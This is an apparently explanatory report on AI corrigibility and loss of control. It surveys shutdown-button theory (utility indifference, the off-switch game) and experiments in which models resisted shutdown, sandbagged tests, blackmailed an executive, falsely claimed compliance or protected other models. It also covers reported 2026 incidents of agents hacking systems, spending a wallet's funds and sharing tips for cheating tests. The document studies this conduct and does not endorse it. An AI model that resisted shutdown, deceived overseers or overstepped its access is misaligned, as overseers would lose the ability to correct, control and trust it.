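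A machine can have the same kind of reason to resist correction. If the company reprogrammed the robot to count only undamaged shelves, the robot would probably work more carefully and move fewer shelves. Its current software counts damaged shelves too, so it would score the change as a loss. It would do this even if it could infer that its programmers had meant undamaged shelves all along, because it would still be scoring the new goal by the old one.

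The argument applies only to a machine that compares possible futures, has information about the button and can interfere with it, so it doesn't apply to a lift, which meets none of these conditions. The time that interfering takes also matters. If blocking the button took as long as moving 15 shelves, the robot's expected total would be only 85 shelves, fewer than if it left the button alone.

### Why rewarding obedience is not enough

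Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the property that such a machine lacks. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite any incentive to resist. They list four minimum conditions:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off;
- it does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
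- it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
- it preserves their ability to correct or stop it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Rewarding a robot for stopping can make it corrigible, but the right size of reward is hard to set. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for a day's work if its supervisor doesn't press the stop button, and a bonus instead if she presses it and the robot stops. The robot has a small fault, and there is a 50% chance that she will notice it and press the button. The robot could hide the fault, which lowers the chance to 10%, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 90%. Either trick would take time and reduce its work by 5 points. The table gives the points it can expect.

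| Bonus for stopping | Work normally | Hide the fault | Behave alarmingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| 140 | 120 | 99.5 | 135.5 |

The robot does best by hiding the fault if the bonus is 60, and by alarming the supervisor into pressing the button if it is 140. It works normally only if the bonus is between 88.75 and 101.25. If using a trick loses the robot 1 point instead of 5, this range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25, so a machine that is good at manipulation needs a more exact bonus. The right bonus also changes with circumstances. If a large order raises the value of the day's work to 150 points, a bonus of 95 is too small and the robot does best by hiding the fault.

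Soares and colleagues therefore examined Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, which continually recalculates the bonus. The machine then always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give up anything to change the chance of a press. It stops when someone presses the button, but the method has two other faults.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy construction machinery and gets a bonus that makes up for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. Making the machinery obey the stop button would take a little extra work, and because of the bonus, the agent has no reason to do even that much.

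The other fault gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it can expect 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points. The bonus for a press has to match that, so the agent can now expect 10 points however the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after a disappointment to make people press the button.

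Soares and colleagues also did not think that penalties for deception would solve the problem. Designers would have to define deception, and the agent would still gain by finding a way to mislead people that the definition missed. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, instead of fixing the heating. In 2015 they knew of no method that met all their conditions.

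In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building machines whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. It might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this risk less serious than Soares and colleagues do, because a machine that can reach its own off button will press it. Its designers would still have to get useful work out of it before it shut itself down.

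### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried another approach, in which the robot is unsure what people want and treats their use of the button as evidence of what they want.

In their game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it. For example, the warehouse robot might be considering pushing a pallet out of an aisle. If the supervisor wants the aisle clear, the action is worth +10 to her. If she put the pallet there to keep people away from a spill, moving it is worth -20. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, and it estimates a 0.6 probability that she wants the aisle clear.

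Pushing the pallet without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-20) = -2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the supervisor always judges correctly, she lets the robot push the pallet when this is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If she makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, she allows a good push with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (-20) = 3.2 and is still the best option. But if the robot is certain that the push is worth +10, deferring is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot does better by acting without her.

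| Option | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot certain it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | -2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges correctly | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 8 |

A robot that is certain its action is good gets 10 by acting and only 8 by deferring to the person, who sometimes errs, so it does better to bypass her. If *p* is the probability it gives to the action being good, acting is worth 30*p* - 20 and deferring is worth 12*p* - 4. With these numbers, acting is better once *p* exceeds 8/9, or about 89%, so the robot doesn't need complete certainty to bypass her. If *p* is below one third, the robot would do best to switch itself off without asking.

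These sums depend on what the robot's software treats as certain. If the supervisor put the pallet there on purpose, a robot that is certain she didn't will push it into the spill and ignore her attempt to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective because it keeps asking. But sometimes a robot should ignore the person. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red button to stop it.

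They also used a model of human error in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under that model, a supervisor who errs a fifth of the time when a gain of 10 is at stake would err only once in 17 times when a loss of 20 is at stake. Deferring to her would then be worth about 4.3 instead of 3.2. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) say that this model of error and the bell-shaped beliefs that the original paper gives its robot are typically unrealistic, and they work out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

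Other assumptions matter more for real machines. The robot has to aim at what is good for the person, and its designers have to give it the right amount of doubt about what that is. Her choices also have to depend on whether the robot's action is good. If she pressed the button at random, the robot would learn nothing from her and would never gain by deferring. The game contains a single decision, and the button is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source might disable the button, consult that source and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a result by Smitha Milli and co-authors that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on what they seem to want can serve them better than one that obeys. A machine that models people well therefore has less reason to defer to them.

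Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a machine accept being stopped. They imagine a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The machine would be unsure how to satisfy people, but it would not question its mistaken idea of what they want. The off-switch game avoids this problem only by assuming that the robot's aim is right.

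### A robot dog and a set of maths problems

Developers train a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on text and then reward it for good answers and completed tasks. They do not program it to calculate like the robot in these examples, so the theory is not enough to determine whether such a model resists being stopped. The AI safety group Palisade Research ran experiments to find out.

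In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog with the task of patrolling a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and direct where it walked. The room contained a large red button that would shut the dog down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model prevented the shutdown after seeing a person press the button. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

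Ten physical trials are too few to give a reliable rate; the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The delay also gave the model an opportunity that it would not have had if the button had cut the power immediately. Still, a physical robot stayed on after someone pressed its stop button, because of what its own software did.

Palisade's main study took place entirely on computers. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a description of the study by someone who repeated part of it. A model has to solve a short series of arithmetic problems and submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, the model sees a warning that asking for the next one will shut the machine down. It can let this happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. The researchers counted only interference as resistance, not complaints.

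Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The results varied greatly between models, and some interfered with their shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 showed no meaningful resistance under the clearest instructions. Landymore gives a rate of 23% for OpenAI's o3. BlueDot gives almost the same figure, 23.4%, for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, so one of the two may have confused the models.

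The wording of the instructions had a large effect. After critics called the original instructions unclear, Palisade wrote stricter ones, requiring the model to allow shutdown and adding that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction", as quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Resistance fell in most models but rose from 93% to 97% in Grok 4. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come from a developer, than when it was in the user's message. A developer who wants every copy of a product to allow shutdown would normally use the system prompt.

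Models also resisted more when a message said they would never run again. Palisade thought such dramatic wording could make a model treat the situation as fiction, so the resistance may not reflect a wish to survive. Models also resisted when the researchers made clear that the shutdown would affect only the computer the models were working on, not the models themselves. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning has taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. According to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, the models often gave finishing their tasks as the reason, but a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong.

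### Survival or muddled instructions?

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought unclear instructions explained the results. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a reply to Palisade's early findings, they built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times with each of several instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once.

| Instruction or situation | Complied at once |
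|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied immediately in 7% of runs. The researchers counted anything else as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit the answers early, so the other 93% were not necessarily all sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions.

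Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. In the runs where it failed to comply despite a warning, the reasoning usually cited a need to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini's situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might reasonably assume that this is another puzzle.

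Google DeepMind had an interest in clearing its own model, but BlueDot's replication obtained similar results with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. The project lasted one week and tested one model. Seeing no resistance in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean frequent resistance in a fleet of robots that people stop every day.

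The reply is weakest on Grok 4. Google DeepMind did not test that model, and Palisade's strictest instruction left little doubt about what should come first. Google DeepMind's researchers did try Palisade's clarified instructions on their own test and found them less effective than their own, so exact wording matters even when the meaning seems plain. A reader of their post also questioned whether the original warning was ambiguous. A pupil who is told to take a maths quiz, but to hand over the pen if anyone comes for it, doesn't normally hide the pen.

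Another reader objected, more fundamentally, that a model that disables a shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving exactly as the coffee argument predicts, since that argument never required a separate wish to survive. Clear instructions may have outweighed this reasoning in the tests without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. Another sentence in the user's request can limit a goal that came from the request, but it may not limit one that the model acquired in training. On this view, the results suggest a risk of accidents rather than a model pursuing goals of its own.

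Both sides accept that models have interfered with shutdowns to finish tasks, and neither has shown that a model values its own existence. For someone standing beside a robot dog, the dispute over motives matters less than how reliably the dog stops. If clear instructions are the remedy, whoever writes them must foresee the conflict between finishing and stopping and get the wording right. *The Law of Stop* (2026) takes this as a reason not to rely on instructions at all, since a model weighs even a firm instruction against other considerations. A model can resist only through the program that turns its output into actions, so that program could enforce the stop instead.

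Some models have also used blackmail to resist being shut down. *The Law of Stop* describes an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which leading models worked for a simulated company that planned to shut them down. They blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, but Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain the difference.

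### Knowing who is asking

A model may have a good reason to ignore a request to stop. Anyone can type "stop immediately" into a file, and an agent that obeyed every such line would be easy to sabotage. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a way to check whether a request carried their operator's digital signature. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming work and noted what a model did next. They ran 63,000 such tests with seven models.

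Most models nearly always stopped. Across the three collections of recordings, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses did not comply. The table covers Terminal-Bench, the collection with the highest overall rate of non-compliance. For comparison, Biyani and colleagues also sent requests that agents could not check, and hid others in files that the agents read while working. Agents were wrong to stop for the hidden ones.

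| Model | Did not stop when it could check the request | Did not stop when it could not check | Stopped for a request hidden in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
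| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests to stop carry no signature, a model that is hard to fool also tends to be harder to stop. Qwen ignored every hidden request, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. Anthropic's Fable 5 did well on hidden requests and on those it could verify, but kept going in 23% of cases where it could not verify the request. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable caution about requests from strangers.

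Caution can't explain all of the failures, because in recordings of real developers' conversations, 61% of them came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some agents said the task came first or was nearly finished. When agents were told to stop because they had used 95% of their budget, Kimi took this as a reason to work faster. Other agents carried on without giving a reason.

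These tests are milder than Palisade's, because the researchers blocked the agents' commands and gave no agent a chance to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would also have got a perfect score. Grok 4.6's low rates do not show that xAI has fixed the problem seen in Grok 4.

### Protecting itself or protecting the work

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement, accept retraining or report its own mistake. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the change as self-preservation, whatever the reason. Agents showed it in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 runs, and in 70% of those cases the change that the person needed did not happen.

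Zhang and colleagues' rates of resistance ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed to stop in about 1% of Biyani and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues count much more as resistance and designed most scenarios to encourage it, for example by having nobody review what the agent did. They even count handing a decision back to the person as resistance, because she had delegated it to the agent. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its cases, and many supervisors would welcome it.

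Pairs of nearly identical scenarios give better evidence about motives. In one pair, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences, which fits a tendency to protect themselves. In another pair, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They seem to have been protecting the clinic in that version.

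Agents also resist the removal of other software. They resisted in 64% of runs when a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool, and in 51% when it would remove the agent itself. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, all of which acted to protect other AI models from shutdown. An agent that supervises another might, for instance, give it an inflated performance review.

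Different causes of resistance seem to need different remedies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share citing the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the share citing the task and did not change the share citing the agent's own fate. It may therefore help a supervisor stop a machine if someone else is assigned to finish the job.

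She would also need to check that it had stopped. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step the person needed but never did. In another 9%, it said it had already taken that step.

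## How strong is the evidence that people could lose control of AI for good?

In the shutdown experiments, the researchers could end every test, whatever the model did. People would lose control for good only if an AI system kept engineers, companies and governments from regaining it, however hard they tried. No system has done that. The evidence that one might comes from experiments on the abilities it would need, incidents in which AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, and arguments about what those abilities and incidents could lead to.

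### Three conditions

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control that would be extremely hard or impossible to reverse. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability against people's intentions, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

The capability condition covers the abilities to carry out long plans, recognise tests, deceive or persuade people, evade monitoring and keep running when people try to shut the system down. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found early forms of these abilities in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns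 in training) to a new server. But models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

An AI system might tend to undermine human control because someone wants it to, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human control. The more common worry is misalignment, which can arise when developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. None of these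 systems tried to stop anyone from correcting it. The argument that such failures could lead to a permanent loss of control also assumes that an agent with the wrong goal would resist correction.

An AI's opportunity to escape human control depends on how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities, but an agent that manages a company's cloud computers could start new machines and copy a model onto them.

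A permanent loss of control requires all three conditions at once, so it is less likely than any one of them. But one condition can make another more likely. People give more access to systems that perform well, and a capable system that hid its aims would look like one that had earned more access.

Part of the February assessment is out of date. Bengio and colleagues judged that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", because agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Finishing tasks often is a lower standard than finishing them reliably, and a day of programming is much easier than months of evading people who are trying to shut the system down. Even so, the limit on the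 length of tasks agents can complete is less reassuring than it was in February.

Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and some later estimates put the doubling time as low as four months. Going from one working day to a working month of 20 days is a little over four doublings, which would take about 30 months at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one if the trend continued.

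### Grading the experiments

Uuk and colleagues asked how much the experiments prove. Their review, published in October 2026, covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the reviewers scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- construct validity, or whether the test measures what it claims to measure, such as deception and not a memorised pattern;
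- content validity, or whether it covers the whole of the property;
- external validity, or whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, a study with mostly "reasonable" scores made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what it found, and a study with mostly "proceed with caution" scores made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property. For example, they called autonomous replication speculative because two studies had identical scores, but one found signs of the ability and the other found that models fell short.

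They also worked out what a stricter and a more lenient scorer would have concluded.

| Property | Studies for and against | Strict scoring | Actual verdict | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 for | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (as with the coin) | 1 for | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
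| Persuasion | 2 for | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by a route nobody intended) | 2 for | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
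| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible" overall. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and does not mean "unlikely". They did not calculate a probability from the eight properties, because nobody knows how the properties combine.

The most common weakness was external validity, or how well results apply outside the experiment. It was not rated "reasonable" in any of the 25 assessments, which include some studies more than once because they covered several properties. Both studies of self-preservation put models in artificial crises. In one, the model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. The evidence on reward hacking is more striking. After training on tasks that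 were increasingly easy to cheat at, some models rewrote their own reward function without being taught to. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behavior.

Better evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get, since no responsible researcher would let a model make a real attempt to escape. The evidence would therefore be weak whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so its weakness should not reassure or alarm anyone very much.

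The review's judgement on situational awareness already looks doubtful. The strongest study it covers found that models lacked it in 2025, but by February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified test prompts as tests. The two findings may measure different things. A model can recognise a test from similar ones in its training without knowing much about itself, though safety test results are equally misleading in either case to someone who relies on them.

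Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, and studies become influential partly because they report something alarming. They point out that even these studies provided only weak evidence. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so he had no obvious motive to underrate the danger.

### What the UN panel found

In July 2026, a panel of 40 scientists appointed through the United Nations published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel concluded that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and the panel found growing evidence that some already break them. It expects the risk of losing control to grow significantly as people give agents more freedom to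 act.

Much of the panel's concern is about how people check these systems. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Current oversight does not reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or behaves well only during tests. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which would leave less time to improve the checks.

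The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Aircraft engineers cannot guarantee that a plane won't crash either, but they can estimate how often planes crash. The panel gave no such estimate for loss of control.

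Its agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is also not fully independent confirmation, because Bengio chaired that report too and at least two other panel members advised on it.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The panel published its findings just before the public learned of a series of incidents at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI then set up a public page for such cases. It added six in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19, the earliest from January and most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

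In one of the 19, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but it carried on. While looking up public data, another model got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. A third found a cryptocurrency wallet whose details were public, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent some of them to complete its task.

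The Australian government revealed a separate case on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information. Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays by the government as well.

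Outside researchers found another case. Since mid-May, OpenAI's agents had been posting on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already made public.

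| Incident | What OpenAI failed to control | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki, from mid-May | What its agents posted on someone else's website | Early September, when outside researchers published it |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | Whose money a model spent | September, when OpenAI discovered it |
| Medicare portal, June or July (reports differ) | Which government files an agent opened | 24 September, when the Australian government announced it |
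| Hugging Face, July | Whether its agents stayed in their test environment | By the end of July |
| Automated grader, 6 October | Whether an AI model that marks other models' work reported its findings honestly | Within ten days |

In every case, OpenAI lost control of what its agents did. It still seems to have been able to switch them off, since none of the reports describes an agent that resisted a shutdown. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) adds that no agent left OpenAI's network. This detail matters most because an agent that runs only on its developer's computers stops when the developer turns those computers off. It needs better confirmation, though, since the OECD's summary is AI-generated.

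A payment or a download may take only seconds, but OpenAI often did not learn of the behaviour for months. It learned of three of the four cases it added in October only in August or September. Until then, a stop button would have been useless, because the sensing part of the control loop had failed and nobody knew there was anything to stop.

The individual tasks apparently simply ended. To keep the behaviour from recurring, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, strengthened its security and extended its monitoring. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September.

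None of these incidents meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. They look like deviations, the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. The Australian government was in a worse position than OpenAI, because it had lost control over who could read its files and could not have switched off the agent even if it had known.

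The incidents have some of the realism that the experiments lacked, since nobody designed them to provoke bad behaviour. But they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. They also don't show that the agents wanted freedom or survival. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the model's responses as correct.

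*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 similar cases from public documents. Most are probably from real use, and the list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, which probably reflects how much each company published more than whose models are safer. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control. The later disclosures make that statement harder to defend for temporary losses of control, but it still holds for permanent ones.

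### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control for good without any AI system deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Jan Kulveit and co-authors make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Barrett and colleagues cite as an account of how people could gradually lose control over years.

It begins with the reasons why institutions serve people at all. Citizens vote and customers choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough will eventually find itself short of all three. Kulveit and co-authors think AI could remove this dependence:

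1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more work, and companies that refuse to use it lose business to those that do.
2. People earn a smaller share of income, so they spend less and pay less tax.
3. Companies and governments rely less on people and have less reason to respond to what they want.
4. Organisations that have gained from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

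Something similar already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with this income needs its taxpayers less and often listens to them less.

So far, the economic data do not show this happening. The United Nations panel describes one scenario in which AI automates more than about 80% of tasks, output rises roughly tenfold, and workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. This scenario is a model of full automation, not a forecast. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

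The third step is the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments are careful not to offend them, because they vote. A country could also tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds, or give every citizen a stake in the companies. A defender of Kulveit's argument can reply that pensioners live in a society that still depends on workers, many of whom expect to become pensioners. No democracy has yet had to work without depending on workers. If the argument is right, people would need to secure their share while they still had the power to demand it.

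There is more direct evidence that a smaller version of the process happens inside organisations. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI, and concluded that as agents prove useful, the people in charge check them less, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This can happen without the AI system gaining any new ability. These findings are experts' impressions rather than measurements, though they fit the experiments on over-reliance. An organisation can usually reverse such a change if it still employs people who know how to do the work.

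Uuk and colleagues left the passive route out of their review, so their verdict of "weakly plausible" does not apply to it.

### Why some experts doubt it

Some experts think a catastrophic loss of control is implausible because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Forecasts about what AI will never do have often been wrong. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The argument about monitoring also looks weaker because OpenAI took months to discover what its own agents had done. The company did eventually find out, but agents that tried harder to hide might have been more difficult to detect.

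Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both have worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Narayanan as a senior adviser. They accept that AI will transform society, as electricity did, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

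If they are right, mathematics scores are poor evidence about loss of control. A model can practise a proof or a program millions of times and find out at once whether it was right. To keep people from ever regaining control, it would have to handle politics, persuasion and opponents who adapt, with little chance to practise. But a model can check whether it has succeeded at some parts of the task, such as getting into a computer or copying a file, and the United Nations panel reports rapid progress in finding security flaws.

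Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail long before it ran anything critical. They also argue that developers do not have to solve alignment completely, because they can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs.

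This argument is good for hospitals and power stations, which adopt new technology slowly, but weaker for the companies that develop AI. OpenAI's agents reached other organisations' computers while OpenAI was still training or testing them, so slow adoption by those organisations did not protect them. A developer can also give an agent access to its own research long before any hospital would trust it. However, once OpenAI knew about the problem, it used the kind of measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

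Sceptics also criticise the experiments. Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, cited by Uuk and colleagues, compare research on scheming AI to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences in sign language, until the psychologist who ran the project studied the recordings and decided that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Researchers who read a model's statements about avoiding shutdown may similarly mistake imitation of text about such plans for a real plan. This warning applies more to claims about what models want than to claims about what they do, since a model that copied an escape plan from a story could still carry it out.

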